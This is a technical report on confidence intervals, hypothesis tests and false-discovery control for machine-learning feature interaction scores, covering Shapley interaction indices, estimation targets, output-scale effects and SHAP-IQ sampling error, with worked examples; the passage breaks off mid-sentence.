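# Confidence intervals and false-discovery control for feature interaction scores

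## Interaction scores and the statistics needed to judge them

A machine-learning model turns input features into an output such as a price or a probability. Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) give the example of latitude and longitude, which each carry some information alone but fix an exact location only together. An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of a set of features departs from the sum of their lower-order effects, which for a pair are the effects of each feature alone. Researchers compute such scores to explain predictions and to decide which terms to add to a simpler, more readable model.

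The scores usually reach the public as a ranked list. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, fitted boosted decision trees (a model that sums the outputs of many small trees) to data on 678,013 French motor insurance policies, with nine rating factors as features and the number of claims as the outcome. Nine factors make 36 pairs. These are the six strongest, averaged over five splits of the data:

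| Rank | Pair | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle age × vehicle brand | 0.247 |
| 2 | Driver age × bonus-malus | 0.141 |
| 3 | Driver age × region | 0.108 |
| 4 | Vehicle age × region | 0.105 |
| 5 | Vehicle age × bonus-malus | 0.096 |
| 6 | Bonus-malus × region | 0.093 |

Bonus-malus is a rating that rises after claims and falls in claim-free years. Strength is the typical size of a pair's interaction in the model's predictions, as a fraction of the overall spread of those predictions. In one split, most of the top pair's strength came from new cars of the brand coded B12. These cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands, so neither newness nor brand alone explains their high rate.

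The interaction strengths don't show which of the six pairs would turn up again if someone repeated the study on other policies. Driver age × region and vehicle age × region have almost the same strength, but when Gao and Sun trained a second model on separate policies, it reproduced on average half of the driver-age pattern and only a tenth of the vehicle-age pattern. An analyst who kept the five strongest pairs would have kept one that the second model barely learned.

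Retraining can change even a ranking of single features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 models of one breast cancer dataset and ranks their features with SHAP, a method for scoring single features. Two closely correlated tumour measurements, worst perimeter and worst area, had a flip rate of 48%, so their order was nearly random. Published studies had presented that order as stable. Each ranking accurately described its own model, but that did not mean it would replicate in another.

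### From a model to a score

An interaction score needs an exact definition before anyone can compute a confidence interval for it. Most definitions come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here, the players are features. A *coalition* is a subset of features that the analyst keeps while removing the rest, and a *value function* $v$ assigns a number to each coalition. The number may be the model's prediction for one input or, as *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) points out, a measure of the model's overall performance.

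Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to choose how to remove a feature. The analyst can average the prediction over values that the feature takes in the data, replace the feature with a neutral stand-in such as a blank word, or retrain the model without it. These choices lead to different value functions, so the same pair of features may get different scores.

For features $i$ and $j$, and a coalition $T$ that contains neither, the *discrete derivative* is

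$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

This is the gain from adding both features to $T$, less the gain from adding $i$ alone and the gain from adding $j$ alone. A positive value means synergy, a negative one redundancy. Zero means that the two effects simply add up when $T$ is present. For a larger set $S$ the same idea gives a sum with alternating signs:

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

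The number of features in $S$ is the *order* of the interaction.

The trouble is that the answer depends on $T$. A pair may show synergy in one coalition and redundancy in another, so a single score has to average over coalitions, and somebody has to choose the weights. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived them from axioms. The axiom that pins the weights down ties pairs to the Shapley value, which is a weighted average of the gains from adding one feature to each coalition of the others. The score of the pair $(i,j)$ must equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, less the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always absent. The result is the *Shapley interaction index*:

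$$I(S)=\frac{1}{n-s+1}\,\sum_{t=0}^{n-s}\,\frac{1}{\binom{n-s}{t}}\,\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq N\setminus S\\ |T|=t}}\Delta_S v(T),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $s$ and $t$ are the numbers of features in $S$ and $T$, and $\binom{n-s}{t}$ counts the coalitions of size $t$ that contain no member of $S$.

In *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens give the weights a simple interpretation as probabilities. The size of $T$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to $n-s$, and then $T$ is drawn uniformly from the coalitions of that size. The index is the expected value of the discrete derivative over these draws. With 30 features, a pair has about 268 million coalitions to average over, so software usually samples them.

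### Three features by hand

In this example, the value function $v$ for three features is the sum of two terms. A pairwise term adds 3 when features 1 and 2 are both present, and a three-way term adds 2 when all three features are present. So $v$ equals 3 for the coalition {1,2}, 5 for {1,2,3}, and 0 for every other coalition.

For the pair (1,2), the only other feature is 3, so $T$ is either empty or {3}. The discrete derivative is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3 at the empty coalition and 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 at {3}. With $n=3$ and $s=2$, both weights are 1/2, so the index is 4.

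For the pair (1,3), the discrete derivative is 0 at the empty coalition and 5 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 2 when feature 2 is present. The index is 1, and by symmetry it is also 1 for the pair (2,3). Yet the value function has no pairwise term for either pair.

A pair's interaction score includes, by definition, part of every higher-order term that contains the pair, so more data will not remove that part. Grabisch and colleagues show that a term on a set of $t$ features adds its value divided by $t-s+1$ to the score of each subset of size $s$. In a three-feature model with a pairwise term of 3 on features 1 and 2 and a three-way term of 2, the three-way term adds 2/2 = 1 to every pair's score, and the pair (1,2) gets 3 + 1 = 4. The pair (1,3) gets a score of 1 even though it has no pairwise term, so that score is not proof of a pairwise term, however narrow the error bar.

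*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses different weights. It fixes a maximum order $k$ in advance and, for sets of that order, gives a coalition of size $t$ the weight $\frac{k}{n}\big/\binom{n-1}{t}$. For the pair (1,2) in the example, with $k=2$, the empty coalition gets 2/3 and {3} gets 1/3, so the score is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 5 = 11/3. The two other pairs score 2/3 each. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) proposes a third index, whose pair scores match the Shapley interaction index when there are only three features.

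| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair (1,2) | 4 | 11/3 | 4 |
| Pairs (1,3) and (2,3), each | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Features 1 and 2, each | 13/6 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Feature 3 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Sum of all scores | 11 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley interaction index gives every coalition size equal weight, and its scores need not add up to the total change in the value function (here 5), whereas Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores always do. Shapley-Taylor ensures this by computing lower-order scores only at the empty coalition and assigning the remainder to the top order. Faith-Shap finds the sum of low-order terms that best fits the value function across all coalitions and uses those terms as its scores.

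The choice of index can change the sign of an interaction score. Tsai and colleagues give an example in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, less 0.1 for every pair within the group. The interaction of any two people is then +0.1 under Shapley-Taylor, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and −0.091 under Faith-Shap. The discrete derivative for a pair is 1.9 at the empty coalition, −1.1 when one other person is present, and −0.1 everywhere else. The indices disagree because they weight these values differently. The empty coalition gets about 18% of the weight under Shapley-Taylor, 10% under the Shapley interaction index and less than 5% under Faith-Shap. Tsai and colleagues regard a value near −0.1 as the sensible answer, though the example suits their own index, Faith-Shap. All three scores are exact, so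 confidence intervals cannot resolve the disagreement.

### Friedman's H-squared

Several significance tests use an older statistic that does without coalitions. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from the partial dependence $F_{jk}$, which is the model's average prediction when the analyst sets features $j$ and $k$ to chosen values and lets the others vary as in the data. With every function centred on zero, and sums over the data points,

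$$H^2_{jk}=\frac{\sum\,[F_{jk}-F_j-F_k]^2}{\sum F_{jk}^2}.$$

$H^2$ is the share of the pair's joint variation that the two separate effects leave unexplained, so it doesn't reflect the interaction's absolute size. Gao and Sun give the example of a fitted model $10x_1+x_1x_2+\varepsilon x_3x_4$, where each feature is +1 or −1 at random and the last term is pure fitting error. The real pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, has an $H^2$ of 1/101, while the spurious pair, $x_3$ and $x_4$, has an $H^2$ of 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

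### Standard errors, p-values and error rates

A published score is nearly always an *estimate*, calculated from limited data or computation, of an exact quantity called its *target*. The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would typically vary over repetitions of the study. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the target in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. If the errors centre on zero and roughly follow a bell curve, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. The 95% describes the method, not any particular interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that a given interval contains the true value.

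Both definitions refer to "repetitions", so their meaning depends on what changes from one repetition to the next. In Gao and Sun's first split, the second model reproduced 78% of the top pair's pattern, with a standard error of about a tenth of a percentage point, calculated from 179,000 rows of data. Across the five splits, each with newly trained models, the figure went as high as 106%. The standard error is right for those two fitted models on fresh rows, but it can't be used to predict the result for a new pair of models.

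A *null hypothesis* is a statement about the target that the analyst tries to reject, typically that a pair has no interaction. A nonzero score is not enough to reject it because, as Friedman and Popescu explain, sampling fluctuations can create apparent interactions in a fitted model even when the process behind the data has none. The analyst therefore needs to know how large a score such fluctuations would produce. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. When it falls below a threshold, by convention often 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant.

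A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure an interaction's importance. With enough rows of data, an interaction far too weak to matter can have a very small p-value. Some tests therefore change the null hypothesis from "no interaction" to "an interaction no stronger than a stated minimum".

A test with a threshold of 0.05 rejects, on average, one true null hypothesis in twenty. That is tolerable for a single test, but a ranked list involves many. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. For $k$ independent tests at threshold $\alpha$, with every null hypothesis true, *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives it as $1-(1-\alpha)^k$, or 40% for ten tests at 0.05. The same formula gives 84% for the 36 insurance pairs, but this is only a rough guide because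 tests of pairs that share features and a model are not independent. Most work in the field involves more than 36 candidates.

Keeping the family-wise error rate low is a strict requirement for a long list, because a single false entry counts as failure no matter how many entries are true. Controlling the *false discovery rate* (FDR) is less strict. The *false discovery proportion* is the share of a reported list that is false, counted as zero if the list is empty, and the FDR is the average of that proportion over repetitions of the study. If a procedure returns 20 pairs every time and exactly one of them is false, its FDR is 5% and its family-wise error rate is 100%. The two rates coincide when every null hypothesis is true, as *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* notes, since every entry in a non-empty list is then false.

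The FDR is the proportion of false interactions in a list, averaged over the lists a procedure would return, so a particular list can have a much higher proportion. For example, a procedure has an FDR of 5% if 95% of its lists contain only true interactions and the other 5% contain only false ones. A reader with a single published list cannot tell from the FDR which kind it is.

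## What a reported score is an estimate of

A confidence interval means nothing until the analyst names its target and says what a repetition of the study would change. An interaction score can have at least four targets. For vehicle age × vehicle brand in the insurance data, the score could describe how the two features combine

1. in one model's prediction for one policy,
2. in that model's predictions on average over many policies,
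3. on average in the models that the same training procedure would produce from fresh data, or
4. in the real claim rate.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same division in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for measuring feature importance. They distinguish a fitted model, a learner (the training algorithm) and the data-generating process, but leave out scores for single inputs, which this report includes.

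| Target | What a repetition changes | A sensible null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one input | The sampled coalitions and background rows | The interaction is no stronger than a stated minimum |
| One model, average over inputs | The rows on which the analyst evaluates the model | The average interaction is no stronger than a stated minimum |
| The learner | The training data and random seed, and so the model | The average over refits is no stronger than a stated minimum |
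| The data-generating process | The whole dataset | The two features have additive effects on the outcome |

### One model and one input

Once the analyst has fixed the model, the input and the value function, the score is an exact number. Nine features make 512 coalitions, and if a computer evaluates all of them exactly, there is no error for an interval to describe. The score has estimation error when the software samples the coalitions or the background rows, which are the data rows that supply values for removed features. Drawing more samples then narrows the interval without any new data.

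The error can still be large in practice. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same explanation method twice on one rejected loan application, with the same model. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. These are scores for single features, but sampled pair scores can have the same error.

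### One model, averaged over inputs

Here the model stays fixed, and each repetition draws new rows (prompts, for a language model) from the same population. The analyst has to specify the population, because a pair of features that interacts strongly only for new cars will have a higher average score in a portfolio with many new cars.

The analyst also has to say whether the score averages the signed interactions or their absolute values. If a pair's interaction is +0.2 for half the inputs and −0.2 for the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 0.2. The null hypothesis that the signed average is zero is then true, even though the pair interacts on every input.

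Even when the target is a fixed model's score, an analyst can easily calculate an interval for the wrong model. *iLOCO* (2025) scores a pair of features by how much the prediction error changes when the analyst retrains the model without one feature, without the other, and without both. One version trains the models on part of the data and calculates the interval on the rest. *iLOCO* notes that this interval's target differs slightly from the score of a model trained on all the data. If the analyst then retrains on all the data and publishes that model, the interval still applies to the model trained on part of the data.

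### The learner

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that a trained model is a random variable because it depends on random training data, so anyone who wants to draw conclusions beyond one specific model should train several. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) defines the learner's explanation as the expected value over models trained on different data, and estimates it by averaging over several of them.

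This target depends on the amount of training data. Burk and colleagues define it for a given sample size, so an interval for models trained on 20,000 policies doesn't apply to models trained on 200,000. With more data, the procedure may learn interactions it missed before and may fit less noise.

Either retraining or sampling can be the larger source of variation. Hwang and colleagues compared how much SHAP scores disagreed when they changed the training seed and when they changed the background rows. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows. Changing the background rows caused more on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 rows each. An interval that includes only one of these sources may leave out most of the variation.

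### The data-generating process

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish model auditing from scientific inquiry. An auditor asks how a climate model's temperature predictions depend on carbon dioxide emissions, while a scientist asks how the temperature itself depends on them. The scientist's interval therefore has to allow for every source of difference between the model and the world, including errors that recur in every refit.

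A small tree can show such a shared error. In an example from Gao and Sun, two features are each +1 or −1 at random. If we set their coefficients to 1, the true log claim rate is $x_1+x_2$. The tree has three leaves, so it splits on $x_2$ only where $x_1=+1$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | True log rate | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |

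In the data-generating process, raising $x_2$ from −1 to +1 adds 2 whatever the value of $x_1$, so there is no interaction. In the tree, it adds 2 when $x_1=+1$ and nothing when $x_1=-1$. More training rows do not remove this spurious interaction from trees of this shape. An interval calculated from refits would exclude zero, which is correct for the learner but wrong for the data-generating process.

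Refits can also mislead when the model has the right form. Marx and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on only one of three features, which was closely correlated with a second. They fitted a linear model to each of 100 subsamples of the dataset, and the models consistently underestimated the importance of the feature that mattered. The subsamples all came from one dataset, so they shared whatever error it contained. Marx and colleagues instead propose an interval that includes the explanations of every model whose error on the data is close to the lowest possible. It contains the true explanation with the stated probability if the true model is in the class they search, but it tends to be wide.

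Burk and colleagues acknowledge that analysts rarely have access to the true prediction function. Analysts have to approximate it with the strongest learner they can build, which in practice is close to studying the learner. A claim about the world therefore needs the extra assumption that this learner's systematic error is small for the feature pair in question, and the confidence interval does not test that assumption.

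### Why "exactly zero" is a poor null hypothesis for a model

The usual null hypothesis, that a pair of features has no interaction at all, is nearly always false for a flexible fitted model because, as Gao and Sun explain, such a model also fits noise. In one of their simulated datasets, only 10 of the 435 pairs truly interacted, but the fitted boosted-tree model had at least a faint interaction on 364.

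If the analyst can compute the interaction scores exactly, no test is needed to tell whether a score is nonzero. If the analyst estimates them from rows of data, a test will detect any nonzero average interaction given enough rows. Suppose a pair's average interaction is 0.001, and its score varies from row to row with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of rows. With 1,000 rows it is about 0.003, so an estimate of 0.001 is only about a third of a standard error from zero. With a million rows it is 0.0001, so the same estimate is ten standard errors from zero, although the interaction is still negligible.

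Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't help, because it only limits rejections of true null hypotheses. If all 36 insurance pairs have some interaction in the model, a list of all 36 contains no false discoveries, but it doesn't narrow down the pairs for the reader.

One solution is to test each interaction against a *strength floor*, the smallest interaction worth reporting, instead of against zero. The analyst should base the floor on the application and fix it before the test, since anyone who sets it afterwards can choose which pairs pass. Gao and Sun's replication test uses a floor of 2% of the spread of the model's predictions, which in their first insurance split meant a change of about 1.2% in the claim rate.

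An interval makes it easy to compare an estimate with a floor. *Gene‐to‐Population Level Responses to Multiple Stressors on the Rocky Shore*, an ecological study, expresses some interactions as a ratio, where 1 means that the effects are additive on the model's scale. It treats ratios between 0.95 and 1.05 as mild departures. An interval from 1.02 to 1.30 excludes 1, so the interaction is significant. But the interval includes ratios below 1.05, which are too small to matter by that standard, so a test with a floor at 1.05 would not reject its null hypothesis.

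The other solution is to keep the hypothesis that the interaction is exactly zero but apply it to the data-generating process, where it can be true. For example, a feature with no effect on the outcome can't interact with any other feature. To test the hypothesis, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, simulate new outcomes from it, and retrain the flexible model on those outcomes. The retrained models' scores show how large an interaction score becomes through noise and the learner's biases alone, and the analyst compares the observed score with that range instead of with zero. *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (2014) develops tests of a similar null hypothesis, that the underlying regression function is additive, for random forests and other averages of many trees.

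### Random error and analyst choices

Two analysts can get different scores for reasons other than chance. Each analyst chooses an interaction index, a way of removing features, a baseline input (the values that stand in for removed features) and an output scale, and each combination of choices defines a different quantity to estimate. Someone repeating the study by the same method would make the same choices, so a standard error doesn't include differences caused by these choices, and more data won't average those differences out.

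For some indices, the score also depends on the maximum order the analyst computes. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes n-Shapley values, which match the Shapley interaction index at the highest order computed and adjust the lower orders so that all the scores add up to the total. In the three-feature example of the previous section, the pair (1,3) has no pairwise term. Its exact n-Shapley score is 1 if the analyst stops at pairs and 0 if the analyst includes triples.

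The baseline input can have a much larger effect. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which presents a method for approximating Shapley interactions in models of graphs, compares baselines on small molecules. Replacing each removed atom's features with the average across the molecule's atoms gave the value function a standard deviation of about 0.2 across coalitions, while replacing them with a vector of ones gave about 6.5. The researchers evaluated every coalition, so none of that difference comes from sampling.

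The choice of background data can make the scores look more precise. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the background rows with a few cluster averages reduced the variation between runs, but the resulting scores could differ sharply from those calculated with the full training data. The cluster averages define a different value function, so the narrower confidence interval is for a different quantity.

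The standard deviation of a score across a dozen settings should not be reported as a standard error, because the settings are not a random sample from a population. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) avoids this mistake in a study of circuits, the parts of a neural network that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. The study compared 7,561 combinations of published settings that each produced a claim about the same language model, GPT-2 small. Two combinations led to different claims 73% of the time. Mahale calculated no p-values across the combinations, because they form a designed grid, and gave intervals that apply only to that grid.

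Almost none of the disagreement was due to chance. The claims still differed 73% of the time when the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, was held fixed. Holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered the figure to 59%. The study examined circuits rather than interaction scores, and covered only one model and one task, but an error bar based on new samples of prompts would have missed nearly all of this disagreement.

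The right tool for such choices is a *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst lists the defensible options, computes the score under each combination, and reports how the result changes. Two indices, three ways of removing features and two output scales make 12 combinations, each of which can have its own confidence interval. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) adds that a wide range of results indicates fragility but doesn't identify the decision responsible, and proposes a way to measure each decision's influence.

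### How a change of output scale creates an interaction

A classifier's output can be a probability $p$ or the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Both contain the same information and rank inputs in the same order, but a pair of features can interact on one scale and not on the other. For example, suppose a model has two features, its log-odds are −4 when both are absent, and each feature adds 2.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
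|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| Feature 1 only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Feature 2 only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |
| **Interaction score** | **0** | **0.280** |

With only two features, the Shapley interaction index is the discrete derivative at the empty coalition. On the log-odds scale it is 0 − (−2) − (−2) + (−4) = 0. On the probability scale it is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.280, a strong synergy. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is nearly flat where the probability is close to 0 and steep around 0.5, so adding the second feature raises the probability much more than adding the first.

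If the log-odds start at 0 instead of −4, the same two features score −0.280 on the probability scale, because they now push the probability towards 1, where the logistic curve flattens. The log-odds score is still 0. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on social network models, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" because it comes from the curve and not from an interaction term in the model.

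Whether two features interact can therefore depend on a software setting. For binary classifiers built with XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, SHAP's "raw" setting explains log-odds and its "probability" setting explains probabilities. The setting also affects scores for single features. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that in a model with additive log-odds and two independent features, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature on the log-odds scale but on both features on the probability scale.

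The same thing happens with real outcomes, and large datasets make it more visible. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) used data on about 300,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database, to test whether the effect of a genetic score on height differs between men and women. The interaction had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹ for height in centimetres and 0.09 for the logarithm of height. Men are taller on average, so a genetic variant that adds 1% to height adds more centimetres in men. Across 32 traits, 188 interactions between a genetic score and sex were significant on the usual scale, and 23% of them lost significance after a log transformation.

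Neither the additive nor the multiplicative scale is correct for every purpose. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The joint figure would be 221 if the two effects multiplied and 30.9 if they added. The data were consistent with adding but not with multiplying. The study was meant to decide whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale is the useful one for that decision, and it suggests that smoking adds about the same absolute risk for them as for anyone else. When the right scale is unclear, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting the test on two or more scales.

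Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of outcomes. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive, and they note that no transformation can do this when an effect reverses direction. In one large study, a type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women. Such reversals are relatively rare, but more than half of the 188 interactions between a genetic score and sex in UK Biobank stayed significant under every power transformation that Costantino and colleagues tried. Other transformations might remove some of them.

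## Error from sampling feature subsets

Evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions gives the exact score for one model and one input, but quickly becomes too slow as features are added. At a hundredth of a second per evaluation, it takes five seconds for the nine insurance factors, 11 minutes for 16 features, and about four months for 30. Evaluating only some of the coalitions saves time but causes *subset-sampling error*, which does not come from the data or from training.

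### How one evaluation can serve every pair

A simple estimator draws coalitions at random and averages their discrete derivatives. Each derivative takes four evaluations and updates the estimate for only one pair. Permutation sampling does slightly better. It puts the features in a random order and computes a discrete derivative for each adjacent pair, using the features before that pair as the coalition. With 30 features, one ordering takes 116 evaluations and updates 29 of the 435 pairs.

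In SHAP-IQ, Fumagalli and colleagues rearrange the formula for the score so that every evaluation updates every pair. Let $w_t=1/\big[(n-s+1)\binom{n-s}{t}\big]$ be the weight that the Shapley interaction index gives to a coalition of size $t$. If we write out the discrete derivative, the index is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\;\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{s-|L|}\,w_t\,v(T\cup L).$$

Any coalition $A$ splits in exactly one way into a part $L$ inside $S$ and a part $T$ outside it. The double sum therefore visits every coalition once, and we can write it as a single sum:

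$$I(S)=\sum_{A\subseteq N}v(A)\,\gamma_S(A),\qquad \gamma_S(A)=(-1)^{s-|A\cap S|}\,w_{|A|-|A\cap S|}.$$

The value $v(A)$ is now the same for every interaction, and only the multiplier $\gamma_S(A)$ changes. For a pair, the multiplier is positive if $A$ contains both features or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one.

The three-feature example from the first section confirms this. Only two coalitions have nonzero values, 3 for {1,2} and 5 for {1,2,3}, and every multiplier is +1/2 or −1/2. For the pair (1,2), both coalitions contain both features, so the score is 3/2 + 5/2 = 4. For the pair (1,3), the coalition {1,2} contains only feature 1, so the score is −3/2 + 5/2 = 1. Both scores match the earlier results and come from the same two evaluations.

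To estimate the sum, the computer draws $K$ coalitions $A_1,\dots,A_K$ independently, where $p(A)$ is the probability of drawing $A$, and averages the terms

$$X_k=\frac{v(A_k)\,\gamma_S(A_k)}{p(A_k)}.$$

The expected value of one term is $\sum_A p(A)\cdot v(A)\gamma_S(A)/p(A)$. The probabilities cancel, which leaves $I(S)$. The estimator is therefore unbiased (its average over repeated samples equals the exact score) as long as every coalition has a nonzero chance of being sampled.

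SHAP-IQ also reduces the noise by subtracting $v(\varnothing)$, the value of the empty coalition, from every coalition's value. This doesn't change the exact score, because the multipliers of all $2^n$ coalitions add up to zero. In a sample, however, the multipliers don't cancel, so without the subtraction the variance would grow with the square of $v(\varnothing)$. A house-price model with a baseline of 300,000 would then have very noisy scores even if none of its features interacted.

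SHAP-IQ also evaluates all of the smallest and largest coalitions, since there are few of them. With 30 features, only 62 coalitions have 0, 1, 29 or 30 members. The method computes their part of the sum exactly and samples from the rest. It does this for every coalition size where the budget is large enough to draw each coalition at least once on average.

### The standard error and two intervals

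The terms are independent and have the same distribution, so the variance of their average is $\sigma^2/K$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one term. The software can estimate $\sigma$ with the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the sampled terms, which gives a standard error of $\hat\sigma/\sqrt K$. $K$ counts only the sampled coalitions, because the exact part of the sum adds no error. The published SHAP-IQ algorithm returns the variance of a single term, so the analyst has to divide it by $K$ before taking the square root.

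Suppose 1,000 sampled coalitions give an estimate of 0.30, and the terms have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is $4/\sqrt{1000}=0.126$. Two common methods convert it into a 95% interval.

| Interval | Half-width | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.96 standard errors = 0.248 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Chebyshev | 4.47 standard errors = 0.566 | −0.27 to 0.87 |

The normal interval excludes zero and the Chebyshev interval doesn't, so an analyst has to know which one to trust. The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent terms roughly follows a bell curve. It is right when $K$ is large and no handful of terms dominates the average. The Chebyshev interval comes from the error bound that Fumagalli and colleagues prove for SHAP-IQ,

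$$P\big(|\hat I(S)-I(S)|>\epsilon\big)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{K\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\epsilon=4.47\,\sigma/\sqrt K$. The bound holds for any number of samples and any distribution of the terms, but it is usually far too cautious. If the average is normally distributed, the Chebyshev interval contains the exact score more than 99.99% of the time.

The Chebyshev guarantee requires the true $\sigma$, but the analyst only has an estimate, which can be much too small if the sample misses a rare coalition that strongly affects the score. Suppose there are 30 features, and the sampler first picks a size at random from 0 to 30 and then a random coalition of that size. It draws the coalition containing only features $i$ and $j$ with probability 1 in 13,485. Yet this coalition has 1/29 of the weight in the pair's score, so when the sampler draws it, its term in the estimate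 is 465 times the coalition's value. A sample of 1,000 coalitions misses it 93% of the time. The score estimate and $\hat\sigma$ then both leave it out, so the Chebyshev interval protects against this error no better than the normal interval does.

Evaluating all the coalitions of size 2 and 28 takes 870 evaluations and solves this particular problem. The normal interval is then a reasonable default with several thousand samples. The analyst should still check whether the largest few squared terms make up a large share of their sum. If they do, the standard error is unreliable and the sample needs to be larger. Shrinking the half-width in the example from 0.25 to 0.1 would take about 6,100 sampled coalitions, because the standard error falls only with the square root of $K$.

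The errors in the pair scores are correlated because all the pairs share the same sampled coalitions. The multipliers of any sampled coalition add up to zero across all the pairs, so the estimated scores always have the correct total, and an overestimate for one pair comes with underestimates for others. To find out which of two pairs scores higher, the analyst should subtract their terms coalition by coalition and compute a standard error from the differences, because comparing two separate intervals ignores the correlation.

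### Why triples need more samples than pairs

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, derive a bound on the variance of this kind of estimator. They assume independent draws, with every coalition size equally likely. If $M$ is the largest absolute value of $v$, the variance for an interaction of order $s\ge2$ is at most

$$C_s\,\frac{M^2\,n^{\,s-1}}{K},$$

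where the constant $C_s$ depends only on the order. For single features, $\log n$ replaces $n^{s-1}$. The number of coalitions that guarantees a given precision therefore grows in proportion to the number of features for pairs, and to its square for triples.

Their proof also contains an exact formula for the variance. The table shows how many sampled coalitions, according to this formula, guarantee a standard error of at most 0.05 when $v$ lies between −1 and 1.

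| Features | Single feature | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,300 | 32,000 | 290,000 |
| 60 | 3,800 | 57,000 | 910,000 |
| 120 | 4,300 | 110,000 | 3.2 million |

The cause is again the rare coalition that consists of just the interacting features. With 30 features, the sampler draws a given triple with probability 1 in 125,860. When it does, the term is about 4,500 times the coalition's value, compared with 465 times for a pair. These are worst-case figures, and most value functions need fewer samples. But an analyst who samples just enough coalitions for pairs shouldn't expect useful estimates for triples from the same run.

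The growth with $n$ comes from using one sample for every interaction. Thies and colleagues show that if the sampler draws coalitions in proportion to their weight in one chosen score, the variance is at most $4^sM^2/K$, regardless of the number of features. For one pair, 6,400 coalitions then guarantee the same standard error of 0.05. Doing this separately for all 435 pairs would take 2.8 million evaluations, so the method is suited to following up one pair chosen in advance.

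### Sorting the coalitions into groups

Much of the variation among SHAP-IQ's terms comes from factors known before any evaluation, such as a coalition's size and the sign of its multiplier. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) removes this variation by stratification, which means sorting the coalitions into groups and averaging within each group. For a given pair, the coalitions in a group contain the same members of the pair and the same number of other features. With 30 features, there are four possibilities for the pair and 29 for the number of other features, so each pair has 116 groups.

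The pair's score is the sum of the group averages, each divided by 29, with a plus sign for groups that contain both features or neither and a minus sign for the rest. Every coalition belongs to exactly one group for each pair, so one evaluation still updates every pair. If $K_g$ is the number of draws in group $g$ and $\hat\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of their values, the standard error is approximately

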